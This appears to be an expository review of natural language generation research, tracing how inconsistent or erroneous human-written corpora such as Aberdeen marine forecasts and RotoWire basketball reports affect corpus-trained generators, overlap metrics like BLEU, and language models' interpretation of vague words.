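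Many edits reflected personal taste. The researchers had expected people to edit only what was clearly wrong, which would have made edits more informative than a comparison with a corpus. SumTime-Mousam always wrote "easing" when the wind dropped, and most forecasters accepted this, but three usually changed it to "decreasing". Individual forecasters altered from 4% to 93% of phrases. The one who altered 93% was among the most experienced and took pride in writing well. We can't tell from these figures whether this person was correcting faults that colleagues missed or rewriting acceptable sentences.

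Other edits were clear improvements. On one day the predicted wind stayed between 10 and 15 knots, apart from a brief dip in the afternoon. The program described a gradual fall followed by a rise, and gave a time for each. The forecaster wrote "ESE 10-15 decreasing 10 or less for a time later", which shows that the dip was a short exception. The forecasters had learned over the years what rig staff needed to know, and their texts contained knowledge that the program lacked. A developer who ignored human texts because of their faults would lose that knowledge.

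### When learning from a corpus works

Reiter and colleagues conclude that learning from a corpus works very well under three conditions. The corpus must be large enough to include unusual cases as well as normal ones. Its texts must be correct, meaning that developers would want the program to produce them. The texts must also be consistent, so that the same data generally lead to the same text.

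They think that medical diagnosis and speech recognition probably meet these conditions. Different people should produce much the same transcript of a recording, for example. STOP met none of them. The team briefly considered using machine learning on the letters from the recorded sessions, but decided that there were too few letters and that the experts wrote too differently from one another. SumTime-Mousam had more than a thousand forecasts and met the coverage condition, but its texts were written inconsistently and were not always what the developers wanted.

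Developers can partly fix inconsistency by treating the author as an input. Correctness is harder, because they need a way to recognise a good text independently of the corpus. Reiter and colleagues suggest relying on the corpus for matters that time pressure is unlikely to affect, such as word choice. That may trust the forecasters too much, because F3's use of "by evening" could mislead readers even if haste didn't cause it.

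### Asking the people who read the forecasts

Readers can provide the independent check that a corpus lacks. For their 2005 study, Reiter and colleagues showed human-written and computer-generated forecasts to oil rig staff and other marine staff who regularly read such forecasts, and asked which they preferred. They preferred the computer-generated texts, which came from SumTime-Mousam, partly because of better word choice. The researchers thought this might be the first evaluation to show computer-generated texts to be better than human-written ones.

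This result bears on whether to treat human texts as a gold standard, because a program that reproduced the forecasters' texts perfectly could at best have tied with them. SumTime-Mousam did better. Its developers learned many of its rules from those same texts, but then chose consistent wording and accepted corrections from experts.

Readers who preferred the program's forecasts may have liked their content rather than their wording, because the program also decided which changes in the weather to report. The researchers therefore prepared some forecasts in which a human chose the content and the program chose the words. In early results, readers of these hybrid texts made fewer mistakes on comprehension questions. This is good evidence that the wording helped, since a human had chosen the content. But the program used time phrases consistently, avoided words that only a few forecasters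 used, and stated times that forecasters often left out. The comparison can't show how much each of these differences contributed, so it doesn't establish that phrases such as "by evening" had been causing misunderstandings.

People may also prefer texts that aren't the most helpful to them. Reiter (2017), in *NLG Evaluation*, classes the study as a laboratory test based on ratings rather than on how well people perform a task. Reiter and Belz describe an experiment in neonatal intensive care in which medical staff preferred graphs but were more likely to make correct decisions from written summaries. The comprehension questions in the forecast study partly address this concern, although answering questions about a forecast differs from deciding when to unload a boat.

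The human forecasts in the comparison were ordinary working texts, which forecasters may have written in a hurry. A developer would find the same kind of text in a corpus, so the comparison is a fair way to judge whether a generator should copy such texts. It doesn't show that the program could beat a careful forecaster with plenty of time.

### Factual errors in human reports

Other human-written texts besides weather forecasts are also doubtful standards. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) argues that developers should not assume human-written references are correct and complete, especially when they come from crowdsourcing, where many people each do small writing tasks online. Even published journalism contains more errors than researchers expected. In *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) checked 40 human-written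 reports of basketball games from RotoWire, a collection that many researchers use to train and test text generators.

Three people checked each report against the game's statistics and other sources, and an error counted only if at least two of them found it. To keep the checkers alert, the researchers planted 355 simple errors, such as a changed score or a player's name replaced by a teammate's. At least two checkers found 94% of these. The reports contained 63 other errors, or 1.58 per report, not counting claims that nobody could check. The true number may be somewhat higher, since the checkers missed a few planted errors that were meant to be easy to find. The researchers were surprised, because they had assumed these texts would be of very high quality.

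More than half of the 63 errors were wrong numbers. One writer credited a player with 43 minutes on court when he had played 34, apparently by swapping the digits. Other writers seem to have copied a figure from the wrong row or column. Some errors are more debatable. One writer called a team "desperate", and the checkers disagreed because the team had won half its games and still had about a quarter of the season to play.

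The same study found far more errors in the output of three systems, published between 2017 and 2020, that had learned to write such reports from examples. The systems averaged between 16 and 23 errors per report, again leaving out uncheckable claims. Matching the human writers would have improved them greatly. But a text with one or two errors is still a flawed standard, because a system that correctly writes "34 minutes" will differ from a reference text that has 43 by mistake.

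Uncheckable claims are a different problem for a system that learns by copying. The human reports averaged 3.25 such claims each, compared with about one in each computer-generated report. Thomson and colleagues think this is because the journalists had first-hand information and knew the teams' history. Many of these claims may well be true, and they can help explain why a team won. But a program that has only the statistics can learn to write such claims without being able to check them.

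## What do the findings imply for systems that learn to write from text?

Anja Belz, a computer scientist at the University of Brighton, used the Aberdeen forecasts for the most direct test of whether a program can learn to write well from imperfect human texts. *Automatic Generation of Weather Forecast Texts Using Comprehensive Probabilistic Generation-Space Models* (Belz, 2008) describes generators that learned all their wording choices from those forecasts, without advice from experts.

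### A generator trained on the same forecasts

Belz first wrote a grammar, partly by hand and partly by program, that covered the wordings in the corpus. For gusts it allowed seven phrases, including "gusts", "with gusts to" and "risk gusts to", without ranking them. A training program then worked out which grammar rules could have produced each sentence in the corpus and counted how often each rule occurred. If several combinations of rules could produce the same sentence, it divided the count among them. The resulting probabilities were 86% for "gusts", 9% for "with gusts to", and less than 2% for each of the others.

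The most successful generator, called "greedy", took the most probable option at every step. A "roulette" generator picked options at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it would write "with gusts to" about one time in eleven. Both started from the wind speeds, directions and times that a forecaster had chosen to mention, so neither decided what to report. The hybrid version of SumTime-Mousam also took its content from a forecaster and produced only the wording.

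In two experiments, people accustomed to reading marine forecasts rated the texts. Nine readers in the first gave a single score for quality, and 14 in the second scored the language separately.

| Source of the wording | First experiment (0 to 5) | Second experiment (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid SumTime-Mousam | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| Greedy generator | 3.59 | 4.79 |
| Forecasters (corpus texts) | 3.22 | 4.50 |

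None of these differences was statistically significant in either experiment. Belz argued that the two experiments together are evidence that readers thought the greedy texts were better than the human ones. But Reiter and Belz report that 21 people in the first experiment who had no experience of such forecasts rated the human texts slightly higher, by 3.62 to 3.51. The trained generator at least did not do clearly worse than the forecasters or the handcrafted program.

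Belz's trained generator also took much less time to build. Belz spent less than one month on it, while the Aberdeen team estimated very roughly that the corresponding parts of SumTime-Mousam had taken 12 person-months. Belz allowed another two months for adding features it lacked, such as wave forecasts. The comparison still slightly understates the work required, because Belz could use a corpus and a method of matching texts to data that the Aberdeen team had already developed.

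Much in these results favours corpus training. The greedy generator always made the most common choice, so it left out the slips and oddities of individual writers, which may be why experienced readers scored it higher. Belz had shown earlier that the five forecasters had recognisably different styles, and that retraining the generator on one forecaster's texts was enough to make it write in that forecaster's style. So if a corpus records who wrote each text, a developer can get consistent wording automatically.

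The most common wording in a corpus can still be a bad choice. For 5 October 2000, a forecaster wrote "by late evening" for a change at midnight. The greedy generator did the same, while hybrid SumTime-Mousam wrote "by midnight". Belz and Reiter report in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of NLG Systems* (2006) that the corpus contained "later" 837 times, "by late evening" 327 times and "by midnight" only 184 times. Yet readers disliked "later", which meant something else in another type of forecast, and weren't sure how to interpret "by evening" and its variants. Retraining on a single forecaster's texts wouldn't help if that forecaster was F3, who usually used "evening" to mean midnight.

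The ratings may understate this problem. The experienced readers could check the numerical data to see which hour "by late evening" referred to, but a crew with only the text would have to guess.

The results do not show that a program can use a corpus to learn which weather changes to report, either. In the second experiment, readers also rated accuracy. The full SumTime-Mousam, which chose its own content, scored 5.07 against 4.11 for the forecasters, a statistically significant difference. The greedy generator, which used content chosen by the forecasters, scored 4.32.

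Belz pointed out that marine forecasts are in some ways ideal for automatic generation, since they have a small vocabulary and are only a sentence or two long. An earlier version of the grammar did not distinguish rising from falling winds, and improving it brought the greedy generator's texts much closer to the human ones. Counting phrases worked well once a person had decided which situations to count separately.

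### Scoring texts by their overlap with human ones

Developers can also save time and money by using a corpus to score a program's output. The trial of the smoking letters cost £75,000 and took 20 months, whereas a program can compare thousands of texts with human-written references almost for free. The best-known measure of this kind is BLEU, developed for machine translation. It counts how many of a text's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the reference texts, and penalises texts that are too short.

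If the reference is "falling variable 4-8 by late evening" and a program writes "falling variable 4-8 by midnight", four of the program's five words match, as do three of its four pairs, two of its three triples, and one of its two sequences of four. The different time phrase reduces the match at every length. BLEU would penalise a misleading phrase in the same way, because it doesn't measure which phrase readers understand better.

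Belz and Reiter compared such scores with people's ratings of forecasts, and the two seemed to agree well at first. Across five generators, BLEU had a correlation of 0.79 with the experienced readers' average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. A variant called NIST, which gives more weight to rarer word sequences, reached 0.82. A single experienced reader agreed with the average about as well (0.80), so a developer who could recruit only one reader might have done no worse with NIST.

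But where the metrics and readers disagreed, the metrics gave higher scores to programs that made the most frequent choice. Every metric placed the greedy generator above hybrid SumTime-Mousam, while both groups of readers preferred the latter. SumTime-Mousam lost marks for choices its developers had made to help readers. The roulette generator also did better with people than on BLEU, apparently because people didn't mind some variety.

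Reiter and Belz later added a third set of reference texts and recalculated the figures. For the generators alone, the correlation between NIST and the experienced readers was 0.84. When they included the original forecasts, the correlation fell to 0.53, because the metrics ranked those forecasts first and the readers ranked them third. This was partly an artefact, since meteorologists had produced the reference texts by rewriting those forecasts.

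The second experiment avoided this by having the meteorologists write new references from the weather data. No metric correlated significantly with readers' accuracy ratings, and across all the texts the correlations were slightly negative. NIST had a correlation of 0.70 with their clarity ratings. Readers rated the full SumTime-Mousam highest for both qualities, but it ranked fifth out of seven on BLEU. The metrics were better at predicting clarity, which readers seemed to value less than accuracy. In an earlier study, when readers found one forecast easier to read and another more accurate, they judged the more accurate one better overall in 55% of cases and the more readable one in 18%.

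Reiter and Belz compared only a handful of systems, so chance could have strongly affected their results, and they acknowledged that none of their correlations would count as significant under strict statistical rules. They advised using metrics to supplement human evaluation of wording, but not to judge content. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) later tested a wider range of metrics on systems that had learned from data. It found that these metrics also reflected human judgements only weakly, although they could help to find cases where a system did badly.

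### Reiter's case for learning from data

In a 2017 post, Reiter saw "huge potential" in machine learning, provided that people understood their problem and their data. In the same post, he warned about the conclusions researchers had drawn from the Weathergov corpus. Many had presented their methods as a way to build a generator without writing rules by hand, although they had probably just recovered another program's rules. Reiter contacted Percy Liang, who had collected the corpus, and Liang agreed that a program had probably written the texts.

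In a March 2018 blog post, Reiter argued that lexical choice needs machine learning more than any other part of text generation, because words depend on context in ways that are hard to capture in rules. He recalled showing a doctor sensor readings from a baby the doctor could not see. The doctor described the baby as "blue", based on its blood oxygen level. Reiter wanted researchers to gather large amounts of data on how people use and understand words, and to build models from it that include a component for differences between individuals.

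The difficulty was finding suitable data. To learn when people say "blue", a developer needs not only texts but also the readings that each writer saw and the circumstances in which they wrote. Such collections take a lot of work to build, and Reiter suspected that researchers found developing new algorithms more appealing.

In 2019, Reiter wrote that commercial developers want to configure and control their systems, so they need kinds of machine learning that let them do so. If readers misunderstand "by evening", a developer can change one rule in a handcrafted program, but may have to change the training data of a learned one. In the preface to his textbook *Natural Language Generation* (2024), Reiter still considered rules the best way to build some applications.

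### From forecast generators to language models

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn to predict words from very large collections of text. Developers usually then train them to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. In *NLG Evaluation: Past, Present, Future* (May 2026), Reiter observes that their texts can match or exceed human quality, and that it makes no sense to score a text against a human reference if we expect the text to be better. Belz and Reiter had met the same problem twenty years earlier in the narrow field of weather forecasting, where BLEU's inability to recognise a text better than its reference already mattered. This did little harm in machine translation, which was then usually worse than human translation.

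Reiter describes several alternatives. Researchers increasingly ask one language model to judge another's output. This works in some cases, but many researchers don't check whether it works in theirs. Researchers can also have experts mark specific errors, or measure what happens when people use a system. Reiter cites a study by Bean and colleagues in which language models handled medical scenarios well when given the scenario directly or when talking to a simulated user, but did much worse with real people, who often explained themselves confusingly.

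The forecast studies also suggest which of the older problems language models may still have, though this is an inference, since Reiter's group studied much simpler programs.

Training on more text should help systems cover unusual cases. Even a thousand forecasts contain few examples of unusual weather, while a language model has learned from far more text than any forecaster could read. But most of that text comes without the data its writers were describing. A model's training text may include "by evening" many times but seldom indicate the hour the writer meant. More text of this kind would show more precisely how often people use the phrase and which words appear near it, but not which hours it refers to.

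Most of the text these systems learn from also mixes the habits of many authors. Such mixing produced "5" and "06" in the same forecast. Language models probably have less of this problem, because they take account of the surrounding text and can continue in the style in which a document began. Instructions help even more. A developer can tell a model to write "by midnight" for 0000, or to give clock times throughout, without retraining it. But someone still has to discover that readers disagree about "by evening" before a developer would think to give such an instruction.

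Texts still don't record why an author chose a word. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) describes a related problem with using ordinary text to study how people's concepts differ. People adapt their language to their audience and to the type of document, so two writers can use words differently without meaning different things. A model that learns from their texts has no direct way to distinguish differences due to meaning, circumstances, or haste.

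Training on ratings should reduce the problem of writers following their own preferences, because it rewards what readers like. If forecasters often leave out the final time phrase but raters prefer texts that include it, training on the ratings can correct the habit. But raters also differ. In the first forecast experiment, one experienced reader's scores averaged 4.17, while the whole group's averaged 3.06. If developers combine such ratings into a single measure of quality, the model will tend to learn the majority's taste, which is little help to readers who want something else. Smokers, for example, divided almost evenly between an easier letter and a friendlier one.

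Ratings can also fail to reveal misunderstandings. A rater who takes "by evening" to mean 1800 may find the sentence clear and give it full marks, even if the data show the change at midnight. To catch this, developers would have to ask raters what they understood or let them check the text against the data.

### How language models interpret vague words

Researchers have tested language models on vague words more directly, mostly with words for probability. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability, on a scale from 0 to 100, each of eleven expressions conveyed, from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model each question ten times and compared the answers with averages pooled from 20 studies of people.

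The models' average answers put the words in the same order as people's, and most of the values were close. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and about 37 for people. The models also tended to give higher numbers. People's averages for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96. If a model writes "unlikely" to mean the probability it gives for that word when asked, readers will tend to think the event less likely than the model's estimate.

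Earlier studies, however, found that people split into two groups over "possible", one taking it to mean close to zero and the other close to 50. The human average of 37 may therefore describe hardly anyone, and the models' answer may match the second group.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models were consistent. They gave a model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Some small models had an average error above 25 points, which is what a model would get by always answering 50. The better models therefore seem consistent enough for a regular reader to learn their usage, at least for isolated words. They may be less consistent in real sentences. Petridis and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models give the same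 expression a higher number when they treat the accompanying statement as true, and that they do this much more than people do.

That finding comes from *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem and colleagues, 2024), which also found that each model's answers clustered on a few numbers, while people's varied much more. Seven of the ten models matched the most common human answers better than individual people did on average. These models are now old, but the result is what we might expect from systems that learn from many people's writing. A model that gives the most common interpretation will suit more readers than a randomly chosen person would, but it will still mislead those who understand the word differently.

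There may be many such readers. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) draws on a 1982 study in which the middle half of the answers for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%, so about a quarter of the answers were below that range and another quarter above it. To build a human benchmark for language models, the 2026 study reduced this range to its midpoint, 70%, and averaged it with figures from other studies. Such a benchmark can help detect a model whose usage is far from everyone's, but it is also a new gold standard, by which a large share of people misunderstand "likely".

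Developers can use similar figures to give a model a fixed vocabulary. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that matches a model's level of confidence to a phrase, using average human interpretations from an analysis of many studies. SumTime-Mousam similarly used a fixed phrase for each hour, but the Aberdeen team relied mainly on how forecasters used a phrase, while this method relies on what people say they understand by it. The method should make the model consistent, but readers whose interpretations are far from the average would still have to learn what the model means by each phrase.

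*TRAVELER* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) kept more of the disagreement about time words. In surveys, native English speakers rated how well a phrase fitted, for example whether Tom "had his birthday recently" if it was one day ago. Models then got credit according to these ratings rather than for matching a single correct answer. The four models tested did worse on questions with "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago" than on questions with dates or words such as "yesterday". The low scores are weak evidence of how today's models understand "recently", because the tested models, the strongest of which was a version of GPT-4, are well behind current ones, and the questions also required them to search lists of up to 100 household events. The same scoring method would work for "by evening".
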